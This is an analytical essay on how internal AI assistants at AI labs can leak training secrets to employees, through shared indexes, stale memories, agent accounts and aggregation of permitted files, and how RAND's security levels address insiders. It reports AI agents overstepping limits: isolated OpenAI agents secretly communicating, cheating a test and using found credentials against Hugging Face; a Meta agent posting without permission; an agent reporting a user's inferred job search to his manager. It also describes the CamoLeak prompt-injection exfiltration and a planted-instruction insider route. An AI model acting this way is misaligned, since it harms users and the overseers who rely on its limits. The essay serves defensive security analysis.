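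RAND offers little evidence for this. It cites two pieces of research. The first, from 2021, showed that an attacker who plants files in the training data of a code-completion model can make it suggest insecure code, such as outdated encryption. The second is CamoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract private code through GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial assistant. The first doesn't involve extracting secrets, and neither shows an employee using an assistant to read material that his own company restricts from him. RAND also reports growing concern among security staff at frontier labs, who may know of incidents that their employers haven't published. The rest of the argument is based on how companies build these tools.

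### One index for everyone

The program that builds an assistant's index has to read every document it indexes. Companies run such programs under a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The simplest choice is to let that account read everything.

Suppose a junior engineer then asks the assistant why a certain model trains so steadily. The search finds the passages closest in meaning to his question, and some of them come from a restricted design document. If nothing checks whether he is on the document's access list, the assistant uses those passages in its answer, and he learns part of a document he can't open. The document's access log shows only that the service account read it on the night the program built the index.

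*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a similar invented example. A junior developer asks a project-management agent an ordinary question about a project's financial risks, and the search returns a restricted file about salaries, which the developer had no reason to expect.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than its user, who can get it to use that authority on his behalf, deliberately or by accident. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, so the compiler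 overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to touch that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy's company found out because it lost data. An assistant that reads a restricted file for the wrong person leaves the file intact, so a lab may not notice.

To add the missing check, companies can filter the retrieved documents or redact sensitive fields in the final output. Existing systems often do one of these, according to *Permit* (2026), which proposes building permissions into the model's internal processing. Filtering is safer when it happens before the model receives the passages, because the model can't repeat passages it didn't receive. Redaction requires software to recognize a secret after the model has reworded it. That may work for a credit card number, which has a fixed format, but a training method can be described in many ways.

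### Training on restricted code

A lab may also train an assistant on its own code, so that the assistant completes functions in the house style and uses internal libraries correctly. Training blends thousands of files into one set of weights, so the model has no separate passages with access lists to filter by when someone asks a question. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) calls applying role-based permissions to a generative model "nontrivial", partly because the model can leak information.

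Code models retain details of their training data. Researchers have extracted real GitHub users' email addresses and locations from GitHub Copilot. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) measured a weaker kind of leakage at JetBrains, a company that makes programming software. It tested whether an attacker who already had a piece of code could tell that a completion model had trained on it. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random piece of training code above a random piece the model never saw, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.901 against the unprotected model. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the model, lowered the score to 0.606 with little loss in the quality of the completions.

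These numbers don't measure how often the model would repeat the code to someone who lacked it, which is what a lab would most like to know. Differential privacy may also suit labs less well than it suits JetBrains, because it hides single examples and its guarantee weakens as the same information appears in more of them. Unlike a customer's password, which might appear once, a lab's main training recipe affects hundreds of scripts, settings files and comments, and a model could learn it from all of them together.

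Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies review any use of sensitive insights as training data and deploy the resulting model only within the same security boundary. Labs would have to draw that boundary tightly, because training a company-wide assistant on the code of a ten-person project exposes the code to people outside the project. Mistakes are also hard to undo. An administrator can delete a document from an index in minutes, but the only sure way to remove it from a model is to retrain the model without it.

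### Copies that outlast their permissions

Assistants save the results of their work. A cache keeps an answer so that the next person with the same question gets it faster, a nightly job may write summaries of long documents, and many agents store notes for later tasks. Each of these can contain information copied from a restricted file. RAND already treats extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate route for theft, such as chat logs, local copies of code and abandoned repositories. Assistants make more such copies without anyone having to decide to.

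Suppose 200 people can open a design document on Monday, and a program summarizes it that night. On Wednesday the owner realizes how valuable the document is and cuts the access list to 12 people. If the summary still has Monday's access list, the 188 people who lost access to the document can still get its main points from the assistant.

This danger is inferred from the design of the tools, not from any documented incident. But at least one frontier lab has described a tool with features that could create it. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal assistant that answers staff questions about the company's data, which comprises 70,000 datasets and has more than 3,500 internal users. The agent can save corrections and discoveries as memories, for one person or globally. The screenshots show why OpenAI wants this. With memory, the agent took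 1 minute and 22 seconds to answer a question about daily users of an image tool that it was still working on after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory.

Most such memories are probably harmless, such as a note on how to filter a table. Others could reveal what an internal codename means or which experiment produced a result. Xu and colleagues don't explain how the company checks global memories against the permissions of the data behind them. Tang told VentureBeat that her team had launched the agent one department at a time, with memory and context chosen for each, but that "at some point it's all in the same database". A single database can still enforce separate permissions, but the separation then depends on the software checking them correctly every time.

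*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test that a lab could copy. It sets up four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stores two secrets, one that the whole group may read and one that only it may read. All 24 agents then search for all eight secrets, using the text of each secret as the query. Of those 192 searches, 28 should succeed and 164 should fail. The test counts a search that wrongly succeeds as a leak and one that wrongly fails as a miss. It counts misses because a memory that returned nothing would never leak but would be useless. To catch stale copies, a lab would also need to change some of the permissions and run the searches again.

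### Agents with accounts of their own

An assistant that runs code or queries databases needs an account. It can use the account of the employee who gave it the task, or it can have its own. A separate account is often more convenient because a long job can continue after the employee's session ends, and because a tool that serves the whole company doesn't belong to any one user. Anthropic's automated code reviewer, for instance, has to read code well beyond the change it is checking. If a reviewer like that quoted a restricted file in its comments, the engineer who submitted the change would see the quotation even without access to the file.

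Agents may also open more than a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) audits what agents read as well as what they report. It counts cases such as an agent requesting every field in a patient's record when it needs two laboratory results, or opening a source after seeing an explicit confidentiality warning. The material stays in the agent's working context even if the first answer leaves it out. To test whether the agent can reveal it later, the researchers cut off the agent's tools after the task and ask a question designed to elicit the material.

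Other software can receive the material too. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) checked whether agents included protected information in tool calls, the requests they send to other programs. Agents did so in 60 of 120 sessions, and every configuration tested leaked at least once. Sessions with a leak disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four fields in the protected profile. Stricter policies reduced leaks with DeepSeek's models but did not consistently reduce them with Anthropic's. That difference may be noise, because the researchers ran only six sessions for each combination of model and policy.

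Separating the agents doesn't solve this if they can still communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service for installing software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents used credentials that one had found exposed online. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI planned to build more isolated sandboxes in response.

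Those agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, not answering staff questions. But METR understood that the service's makers had not designed it to stop users from communicating. A lab that gave each restricted project its own agents would have to check every service the agents shared, including ones that nobody thinks of as a way to send messages.

### Asking the model to keep secrets

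A company could skip the technical checks, let the model read everything, and instruct it to withhold whatever the user shouldn't see. This is easy to set up, and researchers have measured how well it works.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether models answer database questions when a user's role permits it and refuse when it doesn't. The researchers took two public collections of database questions and added permissions for particular tables and columns. These permissions are precisely defined, so software can check whether a model respected them. They also used prompts about organizational roles from OrgAccess, an earlier benchmark on which even OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had struggled to follow several interacting access rules.

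The most detailed results come from *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent searched material such as emails, chats and meeting records and then wrote to someone on the user's behalf. The material normally included four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. Another model judged which items the agent had disclosed and agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

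| Model and instructions | Tasks in which the agent disclosed a sensitive item | Needed items the agent passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to reason about roles first | 22.1% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that passed on more useful material also tended to reveal more sensitive material. The larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones, and having GPT-5 reason for longer made little difference.

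Two of the findings matter particularly for insider risk. Agents generally leaked more in messages to colleagues than in messages to outsiders, and the boundaries that protect algorithmic secrets are between colleagues. GPT-5 also leaked more in response to requests that any diligent employee might write. It leaked more when the user asked it to be thorough, and the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled when the user also listed relevant sources.

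Fu and colleagues, however, tested discretion, not file permissions. The user in each task was entitled to all the material, and the danger was in what the agent might tell someone else. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. A lab therefore can't use their rates to estimate how often its assistant will show an employee a forbidden file. The rates do suggest how unreliable a model's judgment can be when it is the only barrier. Even when instructed to withhold sensitive information, GPT-5 disclosed some in 21.3% of tasks. If the tasks were independent, someone who set ten of them would get at least one disclosure about 91% of the time.

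### Permission mirroring

The standard remedy is permission mirroring, which lets an assistant fetch only what its user could open directly, so the model doesn't decide what the user may see. The index stores each passage with the access list of its source. For each question, the software identifies the user and removes every passage that the user couldn't open before passing the rest to the model. For live data, the assistant runs its queries with the user's permissions, so the database returns only what the user could have retrieved directly.

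OpenAI's data agent has what Xu and colleagues call "strictly pass-through" access, so employees can query only the tables they already have permission to use. When an employee lacks access, the agent flags this or uses other datasets that the employee may see. The company stores material from Slack, Google Docs and Notion with the permissions attached to it, and a retrieval service checks access when someone asks a question. The design slightly weakens secrecy, because an employee who learns that he lacks access to a table also learns that the table exists.

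Mirroring would not have stopped CamoLeak, because Copilot Chat was already using the permissions of the developer it was helping. Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that an outsider could hide instructions in text that the assistant would later read for someone else. The assistant would then collect material from that person's private repositories and send it to the outsider. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Mayraz obtained cloud access keys and descriptions of unpublished software flaws. The flaw was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity (Underhill, 2025, *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*). GitHub told Mayraz in August 2025 that it had closed the leak.

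This is also a confused deputy, although the borrowed authority belonged to another user rather than a service account. An insider with no access to a secret project could try something similar within the company by writing in documents that the project's members ask their assistants to read. Every file the assistant fetched would pass the permission check, because the assistant would be using the account of a colleague who is allowed to open it.

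### The mistakes that mirroring copies

A more ordinary weakness is that mirroring copies a company's existing permissions, including the wrong ones. Companies accumulate over-shared files, which more people can open than need to. For example, someone shares a document with the whole company before a meeting and never changes it back. An engineer moves to another team and keeps her old access. A new folder inherits the settings of the folder above it.

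Over-shared files used to do limited harm, because an employee had to know that a file existed before he could open it. Searching by meaning removes that obstacle. Suppose a lab has 2 million internal documents and has over-shared one in 200 of them. An employee clicking through folders might come across a handful of those 10,000 documents in a year, but an assistant searches all of them every time he asks it a question.

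The one-in-200 rate is invented, and labs don't publish real ones, but there are measurements of related kinds of carelessness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that more than 11% of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organization itself. That figure covers many industries and counts only breaches that were noticed and reported, while most over-shared files never are. They also cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) contain unprotected secrets such as passwords. At that rate, a repository with 100,000 commits would have about 550 that contain exposed secrets. A lab's engineers may well be more careful than the average GitHub user. But exposed credentials are particularly dangerous when agents can search code, because an agent that finds a password may be able to use it to get past the limits on its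 user's account, much as the agents in July used the credentials they found.

Some broad access is deliberate, as with the shared code repository that former OpenAI employees described to Reuters. Even if no file were shared more widely than the company's rules allow, an assistant that mirrored permissions perfectly would let every engineer with access to such a repository ask about anything in it.

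Permissions can also go wrong suddenly. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta that began with a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyze the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed its advice, which exposed large amounts of data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The agent hadn't fetched any restricted files, but an assistant that mirrored Meta's permissions would have given the data to any of those engineers who asked during that time. If a program had been indexing or summarizing the data then, its copies could have kept the wrong permissions even after staff corrected the originals.

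### Where mirroring works

Mirroring each user's permissions keeps the shared index from exposing restricted files, as long as the software checks those permissions before the model receives any text. It doesn't protect restricted code that a model has learned in training, because the model can produce that code without opening a file. A lab has to prevent that leak when it chooses the training data and decides who may use the finished model.

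Caches, summaries and memories are safe under mirroring only if each copy keeps a link to its sources and the software checks the sources' current permissions every time it uses the copy. A summary of several documents should be visible only to people who can open all of them. If 200 people can open one document, 40 another and 12 a third, at most 12 people should see a summary of all three, and there may be none. This restriction can make an assistant's shared memory less useful, so companies will be tempted to apply a looser rule.

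For agents, mirroring works as long as the agent acts with its user's permissions and shares the results only with that user. It controls what the agent may read, but not what the agent sends to a colleague, another agent or an outside program. It also doesn't limit what an employee can learn by having the assistant combine files the employee is allowed to open.

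## When the assistant joins and condenses what its user may read

An assistant can respect every permission and still assemble a secret. Suppose a lab has corrected all its access lists, and an engineer asks how the latest model was trained so cheaply. The assistant retrieves eleven documents, all of which he is allowed to open, and condenses them into a page that contains the training recipe, which none of the documents contains on its own.

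The assistant can aggregate information, which means combining pieces that are each harmless or permitted into something sensitive. Aggregation differs from inference, which is deducing a fact that no source states. For example, labs usually keep secret how much computation they used to train a model. But a maintenance calendar might show that a training run occupied a cluster for 40 days, a facilities page that the cluster has 100,000 chips, and a dashboard that each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Forty days is about 3.5 million seconds, so the run took about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a number that appears in none of the three sources.

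Condensation means shortening, ordering and explaining material. An assistant that turns a 60-page experiment log into one clear page has condensed it, even if the page adds no facts.

### What databases taught

In the 1970s, computer scientists studied inference in databases that released statistics but hid individual records. The obvious safeguard was to refuse any question that concerned too few people. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that an attacker could easily get around it with a "tracker", a set of permitted questions whose answers he adds and subtracts to isolate one record.

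The same trick would work on a lab's usage figures. An internal tool might report chip-hours only for groups of at least five projects. An employee could ask for the total across all 40 projects and get 9.2 million hours, then ask for the total without the secret project he is curious about and get 7.1 million. The difference, 2.1 million hours, is that project's usage. Software that checks one question at a time will allow both questions, because each covers at least five projects.

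Database designers also had trouble with aggregation. Their standard example was an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each number is unclassified but the whole book is secret. One remedy is to count the entries each user has retrieved and cut off access at a limit. That makes sense for phone numbers, which are about equally sensitive, but some parts of a training recipe reveal much more than others. A limit would stop an honest engineer reviewing a lot of harmless code and miss a thief who needed six well-chosen pages.

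### Secret wholes made of open parts

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), which applies to NASA, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. Under the Code's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which applies to agencies generally, if a compilation reveals something new that may need classifying, the case goes to an official with the authority to classify information in the first place.

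The procedure works only if a person notices that the compilation reveals more than its parts. Someone plausibly would notice this in a report that takes weeks to write, but an internal assistant might produce thousands of new compilations a day, most of them for a single reader.

In his 1991 report for the US Department of Energy, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Arvin Quist opposed classifying most compilations. He relied on a rule sometimes called the keystone principle, under which officials must not divide a secret so finely that every piece is unclassified. If unclassified pieces add up to a secret, someone probably failed to classify a piece that should have been classified, and the remedy is to classify it. He also thought it futile to classify a compilation that an adversary could put together himself, and he doubted that officials could apply a rule about partial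 collections consistently. In his hypothetical example, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, and nobody can say how to treat a list of 23 or 499.

A lab could follow the keystone principle by finding the one part a recipe needs to work and restricting access to that part to a few people. This would take far less effort than guarding every part. But some recipes have no keystone. When a lab's lead comes from many modest improvements, a thief who misses one of them still gets most of the benefit.

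Quist made an exception for compilers who add new information. A clerk can copy highway distances into a table without understanding them, and he thought such a table should stay unclassified. But an expert who picks out the reliable results or adds critical comments contributes information that may itself be secret or may make the rest secret by association. In 1991 this took a human expert, but an assistant that leaves out the failed experiments and explains why the others worked now does the same for any employee who asks.

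He considered an exception for compilations that took great effort to produce, with a possible threshold of 15 person-years, a guideline from the Manhattan Project. He rejected it, partly because trade secret law and most copyright decisions give no credit for labor alone. Labs have nevertheless depended on that labor without writing it into any policy, and an assistant now removes most of it.

Two of the court cases he discusses have close parallels in a lab. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release and pointed out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have caught such an attempt early, and the appeals court ruled for it, largely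 out of deference to the Army's reading of its own regulation. An insider could likewise ask an assistant about one part of a recipe each week and join the answers at home.

In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the court allowed the council to withhold a chronological list of its policy studies' titles, including the unclassified ones. The decision depended partly on the list's order, which showed what had concerned the government and when. The court left open a future request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. A list of a lab's experiments in date order would similarly show which ideas its researchers dropped and which they kept funding.

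### The mosaic theory

In secrecy law, this argument about harmless pieces is called the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared intelligence gathering to building a mosaic from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces. Senior Circuit Judge Williams wrote in a 2019 opinion that the FBI's director had described the bureau's test of the idea in 1982. The test, called "Operation Mosaic", involved innocuous-looking federal records released at the public's request under the Freedom of Information Act.

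Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial that pieces of information can reveal more together than separately, but notes that people usually offer the theory as an argument, often for withholding something. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the first detailed study of the subject, found that federal agencies asserted the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid", but objected that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited abuse. An agency can claim that any document could reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and a requester who hasn't seen the others can't prove otherwise. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

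Large computer networks have made officials more inclined to use the argument. In 2008 the US Navy told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists reported the instruction and warned that the policy is open to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

Pozen's objection applies to labs as well. A security team could close any file on the grounds that it might complete some secret, and the researchers it shut out couldn't show that the team was wrong. To avoid this, a lab could require the team to name the secret and produce a set of files from which someone could rebuild it. The lab can test that claim because, unlike a requester in court, it has all the files. It could give an assistant an ordinary employee's permissions and see whether the assistant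 can rebuild the secret.

### How many copies put a recipe within reach

A simple calculation shows how often one employee's permissions would cover a whole secret. Suppose a recipe has six parts, each part exists in m copies, and an employee can open 10% of the copies. A copy might be a code file, a slide or a chat message. The chance that he can't open a given copy is 0.9, so the chance that he can't open any copy of a given part is 0.9ᵐ, and the chance that he can open at least one is 1 − 0.9ᵐ. The chance that all six parts are within his reach is therefore

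(1 − 0.9ᵐ)⁶

| Copies of each part | All six parts within reach | At least five parts within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 8% | 32% |
| 20 | 46% | 84% |
| 30 | 77% | 98% |

The last column matters because a skilled buyer may be able to work out one missing part. With ten copies of each part, the employee is four times as likely to have access to at least five parts as to all six.

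The formula assumes independence, meaning that whether he can open one copy has no bearing on whether he can open another. Real permissions come in clusters. If every copy of a part has the same access list, extra copies give him no extra chances. The probability is then one in a million if each of the six parts has a separate, unrelated list, and 10% if one list covers the whole recipe. Thirty copies are dangerous when people have spread them across places with unrelated permissions, as happens when a finding moves from a repository to a slide deck, a chat thread and somebody's notes.

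An assistant that mirrors permissions doesn't change these probabilities. But "within reach" means only that the employee could open the documents if he knew where they were. In a lab with 2 million documents, he could open about 200,000. If each part had 30 copies, about 18 of those 200,000 would contain a piece of the recipe. Reading them all at a minute each would take him about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Keyword search would be much faster, but only if he knew which words to look for, and a project's codename may not appear in anything he has read. An assistant can search by meaning and follow references from one document to the next, so it can find the pieces in minutes.

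Assistants also miss things. If one found each reachable part with 90% probability, and its misses were independent, it would have a 53% chance of finding all six. With 30 copies of each part, this would lower the employee's chance of getting the whole recipe from 77% to 41%, which is still far higher than a lab would want.

### What condensation adds

An employee who found all 18 documents by hand would still have to understand them, and most of the material would be about failed experiments. An assistant can leave these experiments out of its main explanation and, if asked, list them in a few lines.

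An assistant can also reconstruct reasons that nobody wrote down in one place. Suppose a settings file shows that a training run raised its learning rate over 4,000 steps. An older log shows that runs crashed when the rate was raised over 1,000 steps, and in a chat thread from the same week, staff blame one layer of the model. Someone who copies the number 4,000 can repeat the lab's run, but someone who knows why the lab chose it can also adjust it for a different model on different chips.

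An assistant can explain code in terms that the person asking already knows. An engineer who maintains data pipelines may have had access to the optimizer code for years without understanding the mathematics, which gave the lab some protection. With the assistant's help, he can understand it. This increases the number of employees who could steal the method or accidentally reveal it, without changing anyone's permissions.

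The result may also be short enough to remember. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights because they can be "just a couple lines of code." Some secrets start out longer, but condensing them can bring them closer to that size.

### What experiments have measured

Several research teams have tested how well models join scattered information, mostly using invented companies and people. The most detailed results come from *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 1,001 chains of questions. The answer to each question supplied a name or number needed for the next, and most chains required both a fictional company's private files and a collection of web pages. A second, adversary model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to work out what the private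 files contained.

In one example, an agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market. It then found the figure, 15%, in a private document and used it in a third search about something else. No single search stated the retailer's growth, but the adversary could infer it from the three together.

A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, leaked at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Gurung and colleagues then trained it with a penalty for searches that made leaks worse, which lowered the rate to 6.5% and raised its accuracy on the questions from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training it only to answer better had increased leakage. The adversary's performance matters more for insider risk than the agent's, because the adversary recovered private facts from search terms alone, and a lab's assistant would have the documents themselves.

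Agents also draw sensitive conclusions that nobody asked for. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents 1,000 test cases in which a sensitive conclusion can be drawn only by combining results from two or more tools. In one case, an agent infers from several fragments, including a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid, that its user may be looking for a job with a competitor. It then includes this in a report to the user's manager. An assistant that combined research notes in the same way could give an honest employee a secret she never wanted, and she might repeat it without knowing what it was.

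Dividing information among several agents may not protect it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) splits a sensitive fact so that no agent alone can reveal it, and finds that an adversary can still piece it together from the agents' harmless-looking answers. Having each agent reason about what the questioner wanted reduced the leaks but made the agents noticeably less useful for innocent requests. Having them consult one another before answering gave a better balance.

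Mathematical analysis also shows why checking each agent separately isn't enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) limits how much each agent's output, Oᵢ, can reveal about that agent's own secret, Sᵢ. The limit is I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The paper shows that a chain of agents can leak much more than these separate limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

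A simpler example shows how pieces that are harmless alone can together reveal a secret. Someone can hide the digit 7 by picking one digit at random, say 4, and then picking the digit that makes the sum end in 7, in this case 3. Either digit alone reveals nothing about the 7, but anyone who has both can add them to recover it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on AI agents, describes this kind of combined leak as "the least addressed by per-step controls."

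Logs of opened files can miss inference as well. *PrivacyPeek* separates the evidence an agent has gathered from the conclusion someone could draw from it. It also sets aside cases in which an agent discloses a protected fact that the test never detected it acquiring. An investigator who searched the access log only for a restricted file would find nothing in such a case.

Evidence on how well assistants find scattered material is older and shows weaker performance. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) simulates a software company with chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code. Its products have codenames, former names and decoys with similar names, much as real projects do. The best system tested averaged about 33 out of 100, mainly because it failed to retrieve all the evidence. *DRBench* (2025) sets 100 research tasks that mix web pages with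 a company's private files and include irrelevant findings that the agent should leave out. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score of 33 is a poor guide to what a lab's assistant would find now.

A stolen explanation is of little use if nobody can turn it back into working code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent gets the code for one record and tries to reproduce the speedup of the next, with or without a hint. Hints range from pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) to a description in ordinary language. The reasoning models of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints. That result is also dated, but a lab could reuse the design. It could give engineers from outside a secret project an assistant's one-page summary and measure how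 much of the project's gain they recovered.

No public study appears to have measured any of this inside a frontier lab, with real secrets and permissions. The experiments show that models can assemble sensitive facts from scattered pieces, but they don't measure how often an employee's questions would yield a usable training method.

### Colleagues, errors and unwritten knowledge

Employees could always ask a colleague to explain something. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider their example of the secret training recipe in a lab with no internal barriers, where a colleague answers the researcher by pasting the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. An assistant that mirrored her permissions and replied only to her would have done less damage.

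But a colleague usually knows only one part of a recipe well, so someone who wants six parts from six teams needs six conversations. If each conversation independently has a 5% chance of making the colleague suspicious enough to tell someone, there is about a 26% chance that at least one colleague will. With an assistant, the person can skip all six conversations, though their questions may stay in a log.

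Another objection is that AI summaries contain errors, and one wrong setting can ruin an expensive training run. This would hurt a buyer who had only the summary, but an insider who still works at the lab has permission to open the sources and check. The lab also has reason to reduce these errors because they frustrate its honest engineers, and a more accurate assistant is more useful to a thief too.

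The best objection is that much know-how is never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights in AI research also exist only in the minds of a few researchers, and an assistant can't retrieve those.

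Still, the share of know-how that is unwritten is probably shrinking as labs delegate more work to agents. An engineer who would once have adjusted a failing run by instinct now has to tell an agent what to look for, and the agent's session may preserve both her instructions and the results. A thief who already works in the field also has some of this know-how, and may need the assistant only for other teams' work.

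## What the security-level frameworks require

How tightly a lab should guard a training recipe depends on whom it wants to keep out. An amateur hacker, a criminal gang, an employee and a foreign intelligence service require different defenses, and stopping a determined state is expensive enough to change how a lab works. RAND's security levels pair each kind of attacker with the protection that would probably stop it. Labs and their critics both use these levels, so they are useful for judging what the labs have promised.

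### Five kinds of attacker

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on the theft of model files. It sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and existing resources behind a single operation, so a strong state can mount operations at any level.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
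| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State infrastructure and legal cover |
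| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they care about most.

Each attacker level has a matching security level. A system at weight security level 3 (WSL3) can likely stop an OC3 operation, and a system at WSL4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. For the highest level, RAND says only that someone could "plausibly" claim that a WSL5 system would stop most OC5 operations.

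The 2024 report left out model architecture and other design knowledge, partly because they are so hard to protect. RAND pointed out that an architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and that many staff need to know it. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took up the problem of protecting this knowledge. Their five insight security levels (ISLs) assume the same attackers as the 2024 report. A lab first meets a suitable weight security level and then adds measures to protect its insights.

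The two levels don't have to match. One of RAND's examples is a lab that keeps its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Such a lab would protect its weights against foreign spies, but its training methods only against opportunistic outsiders.

Some protections for weights have no good equivalent for insights. At WSL2, a lab stores weights only on servers, not laptops. At WSL3, staff use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy, and at WSL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave. These measures are practical because hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly, whereas researchers need to read a training recipe to improve it.

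### Where insiders fall on the scale

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled engineer has far less money and hacking skill than ten professionals but starts with access they would have to break in to get. The measures against the two threats only partly overlap, so a lab at level 3 needs both sets.

Below that level, insiders are largely outside the threat model. The 2024 report says this explicitly about level 2, and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. ISL2 includes a few measures that would hinder an insider, but it is designed to stop attackers who have no existing access to the organization. A lab can therefore meet every ISL2 requirement and still be unable to stop an employee who sets out to steal a method.

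A planted state operative ranks higher because OC levels describe the whole operation. His handlers can prepare him for the interview, tell him which secret to look for, and supply experts to interpret what he brings back. That makes the operation OC4 or OC5. An ordinary employee also moves up the scale if an intelligence service recruits him, even though his access stays the same.

The defenses at ISL3 suit an insider who turns against the lab after joining. A background check may miss a candidate whom a state has trained to pass it, and software that looks for changes in behavior has little to detect if that person has collected documents steadily since the first week. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore assume that a state may get someone inside and rely on compartments to limit what that person can reach. ISL5 adds government clearance or an equivalent check, which they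 call a more direct but still imperfect defense.

### How RAND set the levels

The ISLs rest mainly on expert judgment. RAND consulted 20 experts in connection with a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, of whom ten attended and ten contributed separately. Four specialized in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, reviewed published cases, and later asked for comments on a draft, including from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

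The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of stealing an insight. Of these, 38 come from the work on weights and six are new, including questioning by a friendly stranger, hidden recorders and reading over someone's shoulder. The experts answered yes or no on whether attackers at each level could use each method and whether defenses could reduce the risk. RAND combined the answers and converted the result to a five-point scale. It then compared the scores for attackers and defenses to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

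Twenty votes give only a rough score. Suppose all 20 experts voted on one method and split evenly. Even if they were a random sample, the share of all security experts who would call the method feasible could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. If those percentages are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the score could be off by almost a point in either direction. The participants weren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Readers can't check the scores, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer them to an appendix that describes compartmentalization and contains no scores.

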